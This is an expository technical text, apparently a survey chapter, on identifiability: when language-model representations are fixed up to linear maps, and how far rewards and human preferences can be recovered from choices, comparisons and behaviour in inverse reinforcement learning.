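The condition requires at least M + 1 labels. The smile detector in Sevetlidis's experiment had 512 numbers in its representation but only two labels, so it had one difference vector instead of the required 512. This is why Sevetlidis could append a quantity that the head did not use. The label vectors have a zero in the new position, so their differences cannot span the larger space. Language models have far more labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in its representation.

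Even with enough labels, the difference vectors may be dependent. Roeder and colleagues argue that exact dependence has probability zero when a network starts from random weights. This argument is reasonable, but training could still bring the vectors close to dependence. In that case (Lᵀ)⁻¹ would have very large entries, and tiny differences in predictions could correspond to large differences in representations.

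Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, the average correlation rose close to 1 during training. On CIFAR-10 images, it rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

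They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more strongly correlated across models than any of three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. However, the theorem does not strictly apply here, because the models have representations of different sizes and do not make identical predictions.

The theorem covers only the last layer, because the proof requires the scores to be linear in the representation. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result for earlier layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable and the layers after a given layer barely distort distances, two successful runs have nearly the same representations at that layer, up to rotation, reflection and shift. If the distortion is at most a small fraction L, the error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), so reducing the distortion a hundredfold reduces the bound only about tenfold.

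Nelson and colleagues also propose applying ICA to representations that are identifiable up to a linear map. When ICA works, it leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. This makes the axes comparable across runs, but showing that an axis corresponds to a concept requires further evidence.

### Properties shared by all equivalent models

Researchers have found similar linear patterns in many language models. For instance, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often nearly parallel to the one between the vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked which of these patterns must hold in every model that makes the same predictions.

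They first extended the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have representations of different sizes. The log-ratios form a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. The rank of this table, the number of linearly independent columns, depends only on the predictions and equals what Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. In each model, only a part of f(x) with this many dimensions affects the predictions, and the same is true of the label vectors. Two models make the same predictions exactly when compatible invertible linear maps relate these parts. Anything outside them, such as the quantity Sevetlidis appended, can differ freely between the models, even nonlinearly.

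The main linear property they study concerns a text s followed by a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if one matrix B and one vector b satisfy

f(s followed by q) = Bf(s) + b, for every text s.

The paper's definition requires this to hold only in the directions that matter for chosen answer tokens, such as "yes" and "no". If it does, a linear probe on the text alone can predict how the model would answer the query.

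Suppose the diversity condition holds and a second model has f′ = Af. Then f′(s followed by q) = ABA⁻¹f′(s) + Ab, so the second model also represents the query linearly. The argument also works in reverse, so either all models with these predictions have this property or none do. Without the diversity condition, the result still holds if the directions involved lie within the active parts.

Since f(x) is a linear recoding of log-ratios, the property means that the log-odds of "yes" after the query equal a linear function of the log-ratios before it, plus a constant. This condition concerns only the predictions. It is hard to meet because it must hold for every text, including "Answer no to the next question", which is in English but makes "no" the likely answer.

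Within the active part, the two token-vector differences above are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" after every text. So whenever "easy" and "easiest" are equally likely to come next, "lucky" and "luckiest" must be too. Real language probably satisfies this only roughly.

Outside the active part, vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another. Yet published plots often show parallel differences between whole vectors, a pattern that large inactive components would have hidden. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that training tends to produce models with small inactive components. The second explanation would be an inductive bias, which cannot be detected from the predictions.

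The theorem explains why a linear property found in one model would appear in equivalent models, but not why any model has the property. It also requires the models to share a vocabulary and make identical predictions, and the predictions of trained models match only approximately. One obstacle is that a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so no model of this form can exactly match a source of text in which some sequences never occur.

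### From representations to human concepts

These results are about statistical identifiability because they compare models with one another. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) makes the structural claim that next-token prediction recovers the human-interpretable concepts behind a text, up to a linear map.

They assume that a combination of discrete concepts c, such as topic, tense and sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. The concepts can influence one another in any way, but once they are fixed, the context and the next token are independent. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination c,

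log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over the combinations that could have produced y, weighting each by p(c | y). The first term becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context. The second no longer depends on the context. Subtracting the equation for a reference token and inverting L, as in the earlier proof, gives

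f(x) = A·(the list of log p(c | x) for all combinations c) + b − remainder.

The remainder comes from log p(c | x, y). If the remainder is zero, the representation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concept combinations, plus a constant.

The independence assumption is strong because it requires the concepts to include every detail of the context that affects the next token. For example, if a story introduces a character called Zbrowski, the name is likely to appear again. Topic, tense and sentiment cannot account for its spelling, so the concepts would have to include the name itself. The proof does not require these variables to be ones that people would recognise as concepts.

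Removing the remainder requires further assumptions. In the exact case, the context and next token together determine the combination of concepts. Every other combination then has probability zero, but the average still includes those that could have produced the token in another context. The remainder therefore contains the logarithm of zero, and the proof does not justify setting the remainder to zero.

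In the approximate case, the context and token leave a small probability ε for all the other combinations. The theorem adds two conditions on the M + 1 tokens used to build L:

- The distribution p(c | y) must differ very little between these tokens, and the permitted difference shrinks as ε approaches zero.
- For any context, replacing one of these tokens with the reference token must change log p(c | x, y) by at most δ, where δ also approaches zero.

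The second condition undermines the result. By Bayes' rule, the change in log p(c | x, y) equals the tokens' log-odds given the concepts minus their log-odds given the context. The log-odds given the concepts do not depend on the context, so the log-odds given the context can vary by at most 2δ from one context to another. With δ = 0.1, if one token is ten times as likely as the reference token after some text, it must be at least eight times as likely after every other text. In real language, these ratios vary far more between contexts.

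These are also the log-odds that determine f(x). As δ approaches zero, the representation becomes the same for every context unless L is close to singular. A nearly singular L would let the representation vary, but it would also magnify the remainder. The proof's bound on the remainder is at least δ, which is half of the largest possible variation in the log-odds. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the concepts explain how the representation varies.

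Liu and colleagues tried to check the first condition on a real language model. They trained probes for 27 contrasts, such as male and female or country and capital, and used the probes' outputs, rescaled to sum to 1, in place of the concepts' probabilities. The estimated difference between distributions was at most 0.294. The product of this difference and |log ε| bounds part of the remainder and was at most 0.086.

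But their estimate of ε was 0.747, even though they took it from the texts with the most concentrated probabilities. The product is small mainly because log 0.747 is close to zero. If ε were 0.01, which is more in line with the theorem's assumptions, the product would be 1.35 for the same difference. The 27 contrasts are not mutually exclusive alternatives, so using them as a stand-in may badly overestimate ε. Either way, the check does not show that the assumptions hold.

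Their other experiments are good evidence for a more modest conclusion, that the contrasts they studied are linearly decodable. For each contrast, they compared the average difference between paired words' representations with the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the words. In several families of language models, the two directions matched well for the same contrast and less well for different ones. This held when they computed the two directions from separate halves of the data, and they used shuffled labels as a chance baseline. The experiments do not test whether the representation consists of log-probabilities of concepts, because a classifier's weights would tend to align with the average difference in many other kinds of representation.

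Even if the theorem held, "up to a linear map" would be a weaker guarantee here than in Roeder and colleagues' result. The matrix A has a column for every combination of concepts, which could easily be millions, while the representation may have only a few thousand numbers. Such a matrix has no inverse, and many different lists of log-probabilities would give the same representation. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of columns by using a separate list of probabilities for each concept, assuming that the context almost completely determines the concepts. They acknowledge that recovering the concepts from the representation is still ill-posed, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any one context.

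## Rewards recovered from choices when the choice rule is known

Choices can determine rewards if the choice rule, which links rewards to behaviour, is known. For example, people might always pick the best option, or they might pick better options more often. Similarly, a network's predictions can determine its last representation up to a linear map because the softmax that links the two is known.

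The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, and the return of a path is the sum of its discounted rewards. In reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward from behaviour.

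In one of the earliest papers on the inverse problem, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that it has many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the other solutions fit the behaviour equally well.

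### Potential shaping

Suppose a person lives in town A or town B and decides each month whether to stay or move. Staying in A is worth 0.6, staying in B is worth 1, and a month spent moving is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, staying in A forever has a return of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Moving from A to B and staying there has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to live in B.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. It then changes the reward for going from s to s′ with action a:

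R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let the potential be 0 for A and 10 for B.

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Moving to B and staying there now earns an extra 9 at once and loses 1 in every later month. The discounted losses are 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the return is unchanged. Moving to B and straight back changes the return by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The return is also unchanged on every other infinite path from A, because the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from the return. Every path from B therefore loses 10, which does not affect the choice between those paths.

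The original reward describes someone who likes living in B, while the new one describes someone who behaves identically but likes arriving in B, gets nothing from living there and would hate to leave.

### What each kind of evidence determines

Potential shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that evidence may not reveal. Skalse and colleagues worked out, for many kinds of evidence, which changes can't be detected even with unlimited data. Redistribution is another. It alters the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose it rains after half of a farmer's sowings. A reward of 4 for rain and 0 for drought leads to the same decisions about sowing as a reward of 2 in either case.

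In the table below, a trajectory is an infinite path from a possible starting state, and a fragment is a finite stretch of a path and can begin anywhere. "Equal-start shaping" means potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential.

| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
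| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Equal-start shaping |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least equal-start shaping and positive scaling |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Equal-start shaping and positive scaling |

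No source determines the reward for a step that can never happen, and trajectories also give no information about the reward for steps that can't be reached from the starting states.

An optimal policy only loosely constrains the size of a reward. In the example, the person would leave A whenever staying there is worth less than 0.9, even if it is worth −1,000. The result in the table also assumes that the policy takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out zero reward, because the person would then sometimes leave B.

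A Boltzmann policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. The two common versions leave the same ambiguity. In the version that Cao and colleagues study, the agent also gets a bonus for varied choices. With λ = 1, a person of this kind stays in A 55.7 per cent of the time if staying is worth 0.6, and 64.4 per cent if it is worth 0.8. The person lingers in A partly because a noisy chooser will not remain in B for long. The two rewards can be told apart only because the choices are noisy, since an optimal person would leave A at once in both cases.

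Most of these sources are good enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. Noiseless comparisons are the exception because, as in the earlier example with three prizes, a ranking does not determine whether a sure prize is better than a gamble. Choices between lotteries provide this information.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

In the standard model of noisy comparisons, a person who compares fragments with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

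p = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better fragment. Rearranging gives G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). If β is 1, a person who prefers the second fragment 73 per cent of the time values it about 1 more than the first, and one who prefers it 88 per cent of the time values it about 2 more. A person who never made mistakes would prefer the second fragment every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only the order.

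To recover a single reward, Skalse and colleagues compare a one-step fragment with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. In the example, people would prefer a month in B to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time under the original reward, but only 50 per cent under the shaped one. This comparison distinguishes two rewards that no observation of behaviour could tell apart. However, it requires annotators to judge whether a month in B is better than nothing at all, which is a strange question. If people compared only clips of equal length, nobody could detect a constant added to every reward.

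The extra information comes from the exact form of the noise. If annotators picked the worse fragment 10 per cent of the time regardless of the difference in return, their answers would again determine only the order of the returns. If β is unknown, the returns are identifiable only up to scale, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

### Comparisons within one prompt

Developers of language models often train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same formula with β set to 1. For a prompt x and replies y₁ and y₂, the log-odds that an annotator prefers y₁ are

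r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding any quantity c(x) to the reward of every reply to x leaves this difference unchanged. Conversely, suppose two reward functions r and r′ give the same probabilities for all pairs of replies to x. Pick a reference reply y₀. Then r′(x, y) − r′(x, y₀) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) for every y, so

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀).

Such data therefore determine the reward only up to a constant c(x) for each prompt x. This ambiguity is the simplest case of potential shaping, where the prompt is the starting state, a reply ends the process, and c(x) is minus the potential of the prompt.

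For example, suppose two replies to a request for a recipe have rewards of 2 and 1, and two replies to a medical question have rewards of −4 and −5. Annotators prefer the better reply 73 per cent of the time in both cases. Medical rewards of 7 and 6 would fit the data equally well.

The ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of the best reply to a given prompt, and it cancels when someone compares two models' average rewards on the same prompts. But it makes some other uses unsafe, such as sending every reply with a negative reward to a human reviewer, or finding the prompts that a model handles worst. A trained reward model still produces definite results in these cases, but they come from its inductive bias and not from the comparisons.

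Comparisons between replies to different prompts would help link the prompts' separate constants. In Skalse and colleagues' result for trajectories, only one constant remains undetermined overall, because people also compare trajectories with different starting states. With n prompts, n − 1 well-chosen cross-prompt pairs would be enough to link all the constants, if many annotators judged each pair.

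### What one agent's behaviour leaves open

Cao and colleagues describe the ambiguity for a single noisy agent whose reward depends only on the state and action. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in state s. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then the value of being in s. Any value function is therefore compatible with any behaviour.

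Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one per state. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that replacing the true reward with this one shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in expected return between any two policies is identifiable even though the reward is not. They warn that this generally fails if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

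Economists, who call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice, reached many of these results first. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the models grew out of McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. Economists usually assume that people choose perfectly but respond to passing influences that the analyst cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with a standard distribution for these influences, the model gives the same choice probabilities as one in which the agent gets a bonus for varied choices. Data on states and actions therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however much is collected.

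Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that behaviour leaves one free number per state, and with a remedy that uses an anchor. If the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state, the behaviour determines all the others. In the example, suppose we know that moving is worth 0. The noisy person moves out of A 44.3 per cent of the time and out of B 20.2 per cent of the time. Applying the formula to the two moves gives two equations:

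v(A) = 0.9 v(B) − log 0.443 and v(B) = 0.9 v(A) − log 0.202.

The solution is about 11.85 for A and 12.26 for B. Putting these values into the formula gives the correct rewards, 0.6 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation because, whatever the behaviour, some reward with the assumed anchor values will fit it. Behaviour therefore can never show that the anchor is wrong. If the person's reward for moving were actually negative, the same calculation would still give an answer, but its values for staying would be wrong.

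### Several agents or environments

Observing a second agent with the same reward can replace the anchor. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two noisy agents determines their shared reward up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. The constant does not affect behaviour in a process that never ends.

The example of the two towns shows why a second discount factor helps. If a change to the reward alters neither the choices of a person with γ = 0.9 nor those of a person with γ = 0.5, it must be potential shaping for both, with potential Φ for the first and Ψ for the second.

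- Staying in a town changes the reward by −0.1Φ according to the first and by −0.5Ψ according to the second. These are the same change, so Ψ = Φ/5 in both towns.
- The change for moving out of A minus the change for staying there is 0.9(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) according to the first. According to the second it is 0.5(Ψ(B) − Ψ(A)), which equals 0.1(Φ(B) − Φ(A)).
- These can be equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), and then every step's reward changes by the same amount.

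The shaped reward in the earlier table fails this test. An optimal but impatient person with γ = 0.5 and the original reward would stay in A, for a return of 1.2 instead of 1. With the shaped reward, the same person would move to B to collect the 9.

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as they state it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on the rank of a matrix. For each action a, write the block

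( I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ ),

where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the two agents' transition probabilities under that action. Stack the blocks for all the actions. With n states, the unknowns are the n state values of each agent, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three agents, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to stack the differences T₁ − Tₐ between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and to check for rank n − 1. The actions must therefore lead to sufficiently different places. The two towns pass, since the rank is 1.

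Passing the test may not be enough in practice, because analysts have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues prove that the conclusion still holds with errors of up to ε in each matrix (in the spectral norm) if the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. For the two towns, this singular value is about 0.33 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, so the guarantee covers errors of up to 0.18. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 0.0075, and the guarantee covers errors only up to 0.004.

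A single agent can be enough if it has a known deadline and its reward does not change over time. In the last month, the person in the example compares only immediate rewards, so their choices reveal the difference in reward between staying and moving in each town. Their choices in the month before also reveal how much more it is worth to start the last month in B than in A. Together, these differences determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, extending earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2021).

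Some parts of a reward can't be recovered no matter how many agents are observed. Suppose the weather in the example is sunny or wet regardless of what anyone does. A person who gets an extra reward of 5 in every sunny month makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable like this that evolves on its own. Such variables are common in economics. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, where productivity changes at random, the matrix for two agents had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became fully identifiable when Rolland and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and new investment.

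Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is such a weighted sum, the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Errors in combinations of weights that barely affect behaviour count for little in this measure, so the measured error can be small while those combinations remain unknown.

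### Rewards in new environments

One reason to recover a reward instead of copying behaviour is to predict what people would do if circumstances changed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and hardly varied. Economists could not predict from past behaviour alone how drivers would respond to lower taxes, so they estimated the drivers' preferences and simulated the change.

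A reward that fits perfectly in one environment can fail badly in another. Suppose the road from A to B closes, so anyone who tries to move remains in A. Under the original reward, trying to move is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.6, so the person stays. But if an analyst has learned the shaped reward as a function of state and action alone, trying to move from A is worth 9, and an agent trained on this reward would try to move every month.

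If the reward also depended on the next state, potential shaping would preserve the optimal policies under any dynamics. It would add 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 to the reward for an attempt that ended in A, as the definition requires. But nobody saw such an attempt while the road was open, so the evidence doesn't constrain its reward.

The problem also affects outcomes that the data do contain. Suppose that sowing is worth 2 to the farmer whether or not it rains, and that rain follows half of the sowings in the data. A reward of −58 for rain and 62 for drought has the correct average of 2 in that region. In a new region where rain follows 60 per cent of sowings, its average is 0.6 × (−58) + 0.4 × 62 = −10, so an agent that learned this reward would value sowing there at −10 instead of 2.

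The figure of −10 was arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that any target values can be chosen for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed. Some reward will have exactly those expected values in the new environment while differing from the true reward only by redistribution in the old one. The proof uses two linear equations for each such state and action, one for the old average and one for the new. These always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. The result holds however small the change in the dynamics is, although a smaller change requires more extreme rewards.

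This negative result applies to any evidence computable from the values Q, including optimal and Boltzmann policies. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments or trajectories, because annotators see whether it rained and can judge the two outcomes separately. The result also requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, the farmer's two rewards must be equal and redistribution is impossible. Even with that restriction, a reward recovered from a single environment may not transfer, as the closed road example shows.

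Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, tries to separate the reward from shaping during training. According to Kang, this is guaranteed to work only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact optimum.

Data from several environments can help even when they do not identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two agents' behaviour leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Optimal here includes the bonus for varied choices. They tested this in a simulated grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushes the agent. The reward is not identifiable in this grid because the wind evolves on its own. After observing four agents under different wind patterns,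 they recovered a reward that differed from the true one but led to the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

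## Values inferred when the choice rule is unknown

The results in the previous section assume that the analyst knows how rewards lead to choices. Nobody knows this for real people, who put things off, misjudge risks and follow habits. A choice can therefore reflect a mistake instead of a preference.

Suppose a person in the example of the two towns always stays where they are. As before, a month in B is worth 1 and a month spent moving is worth 0, so staying in A is optimal exactly when a month there is worth at least γ. A far-sighted person with γ = 0.9 would stay if a month in A were worth 0.95 to them, and an impatient person with γ = 0.5 would stay even if it were worth 0.6. If long-run returns are calculated with γ = 0.9 for both, helping the impatient person move would raise their return from 6 to 9, but helping the far-sighted person move would lower theirs from 9.5 to 9. Both people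 behave identically, so a helper can't tell from their behaviour which one they are dealing with.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and p is a choice rule, which they call a planner. The choice rule can be any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and the person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R). They assume the analyst knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation adds nothing.

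For every policy π and every reward function R, some choice rule p satisfies p(R) = π, such as the rule that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function.

This does not depend on one strange rule. The two towns allow four policies, since the person can stay or move in each. A choice rule assigns one of these policies to each reward, so three candidate rewards give 4³ = 64 possible rules. For each reward, exactly 16 of them produce the observed policy. An analyst who considers all 64 equally likely, whatever the reward, therefore learns nothing about the reward from the behaviour.

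Not knowing the true reward can lead an assistant to follow a poor policy. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that any policy has, under some reward in the set, at least half of the largest possible regret. This holds because the set contains the negative of each of its rewards. A policy's regret under R is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and its regret under −R is the policy's return under R minus the worst possible return under R. These add up to the full range of returns, so at least one of them is half the range or more. In the two towns, with γ = 0.9, returns can range from −10 to 10, so every policy has a regret of at least 10 under some reward.

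This is a worst case, and the reward that produces it might be very implausible. The natural next step is to give more weight to plausible pairs.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any policy π, they then construct three degenerate pairs that fit it.

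- The indifferent rule returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing.
- The greedy rule takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The person's only goal is to do what they in fact do.
- The anti-greedy rule takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do and always does it.

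All the pairs in this table produce a person who never moves.

| Choice rule | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (γ = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.9) | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Impatient, seeking the lowest return | −0.6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The degenerate pairs are simple because they can be built from any fitting pair with little extra code. Adding one instruction to the fitting pair's program, to apply the rule to the reward, gives a program for π. A few more instructions, such as "return 1 if the action matches π", turn that into a program for a degenerate pair. If the shortest program for any fitting pair has 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200, then each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits.

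That is not enough to show that Occam's razor fails. The usual simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program length, so a difference of 200 bits would be decisive. If the intended pair had the shortest program, the prior could still favour it overwhelmingly. The argument also needs the premise that the intended pair's program is much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give three reasons.

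One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about biases. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. But the policy already contains what each person would pay in every situation, so this argument shows only that the pair and the policy are both complex. Another argument is that no one has found a simple method for extracting preferences from behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the shortest program for something can be very hard to find.

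The best reason for the conjecture is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. If many decompositions seem reasonable to somebody, selecting one takes information that is not in the policy. Even so, the shortest program for the policy might happen to use one of them. The conjecture is plausible, partly because a brain may not be divided into a reward and a choice rule, but it is unproven.

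The last row of the table does not depend on that premise. If (p, R) fits, then −R also fits when paired with a rule that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. The same short instruction converts either pair into the other, so their lengths are close. Which is shorter depends on details of the programming language unrelated to what the person wants. This is the most damaging part of the result because an assistant that got the sign wrong would work to make the person's life as bad as possible.

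### Other languages and other measures of simplicity

Program length depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the single character "0" could stand for the intended pair, while every degenerate pair took millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, which have short programs for a few basic operations, including applying a rule to a reward, reversing a sign and finding the action with the highest value. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the requirement is mild, and ordinary programming languages meet it. To design a language that favours the intended pair, someone would already have to know which pair that was.

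Counting running time as well as length penalises the greedy rule, which has to run π once for every available action, but not the indifferent rule, which runs π only once. The greedy rule also avoids this penalty if it can read the reward program, detect that it contains π and run π directly. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of the situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

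### Evidence from inside the agent

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it may not apply to other kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably has the tens. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other.

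We could tell the two apart if we knew her algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and variables in a brain have no labels. So looking inside replaces the problem of inferring rewards with that of finding out what an internal variable means. This is still progress, because researchers can test a variable's causal role by intervening on it, as with the networks discussed earlier.

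### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no observation of behaviour could establish. They call these normative assumptions. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, these are assumptions that the evidence cannot contradict.

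The assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy pair and the reversed impatient pair. Distinguishing the impatient person from the far-sighted one takes a further assumption about how patient people are.

How many assumptions are needed is an open question. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "this effect of anchoring is a bias", teach a system roughly what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction, which without those examples would only be more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, such as liking some food, and has less in common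 with hindsight bias. A system would then misclassify whatever the examples did not cover, and greater intelligence would not help, because the problem would be in the categories.

In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people often save less than they think they should. If the same preferences lie behind both behavior and approval, the difference must come from bias. The proposal could reduce the number of labels needed, but assuming that the preferences are the same is itself a normative assumption. Someone might approve of saving only because it sounds responsible.

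### Learning biases and rewards together

Practical methods build their assumptions into a model's structure or training. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trains a neural network to act as the choice rule and estimates the reward at the same time. Training both from scratch fails because maximising a reward and minimising its negative produce the same behaviour. The paper offers two remedies.

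One remedy is to train the choice rule first on tasks with known rewards, which serve as anchors. Suppose the person who never moves also takes £100 today over £150 next month, and we know that the value of money to them is proportional to the amount. Then 100 is greater than 150γ, so γ is below 2/3, which rules out the far-sighted explanation. This assumes the person is equally impatient about money and about where to live. The other remedy needs no known rewards. It starts with an optimal choice rule and then trains the rule and the reward together. The optimal rule and its opposite still fit equally well, so this method relies on the inductive bias that training stays near its starting point.

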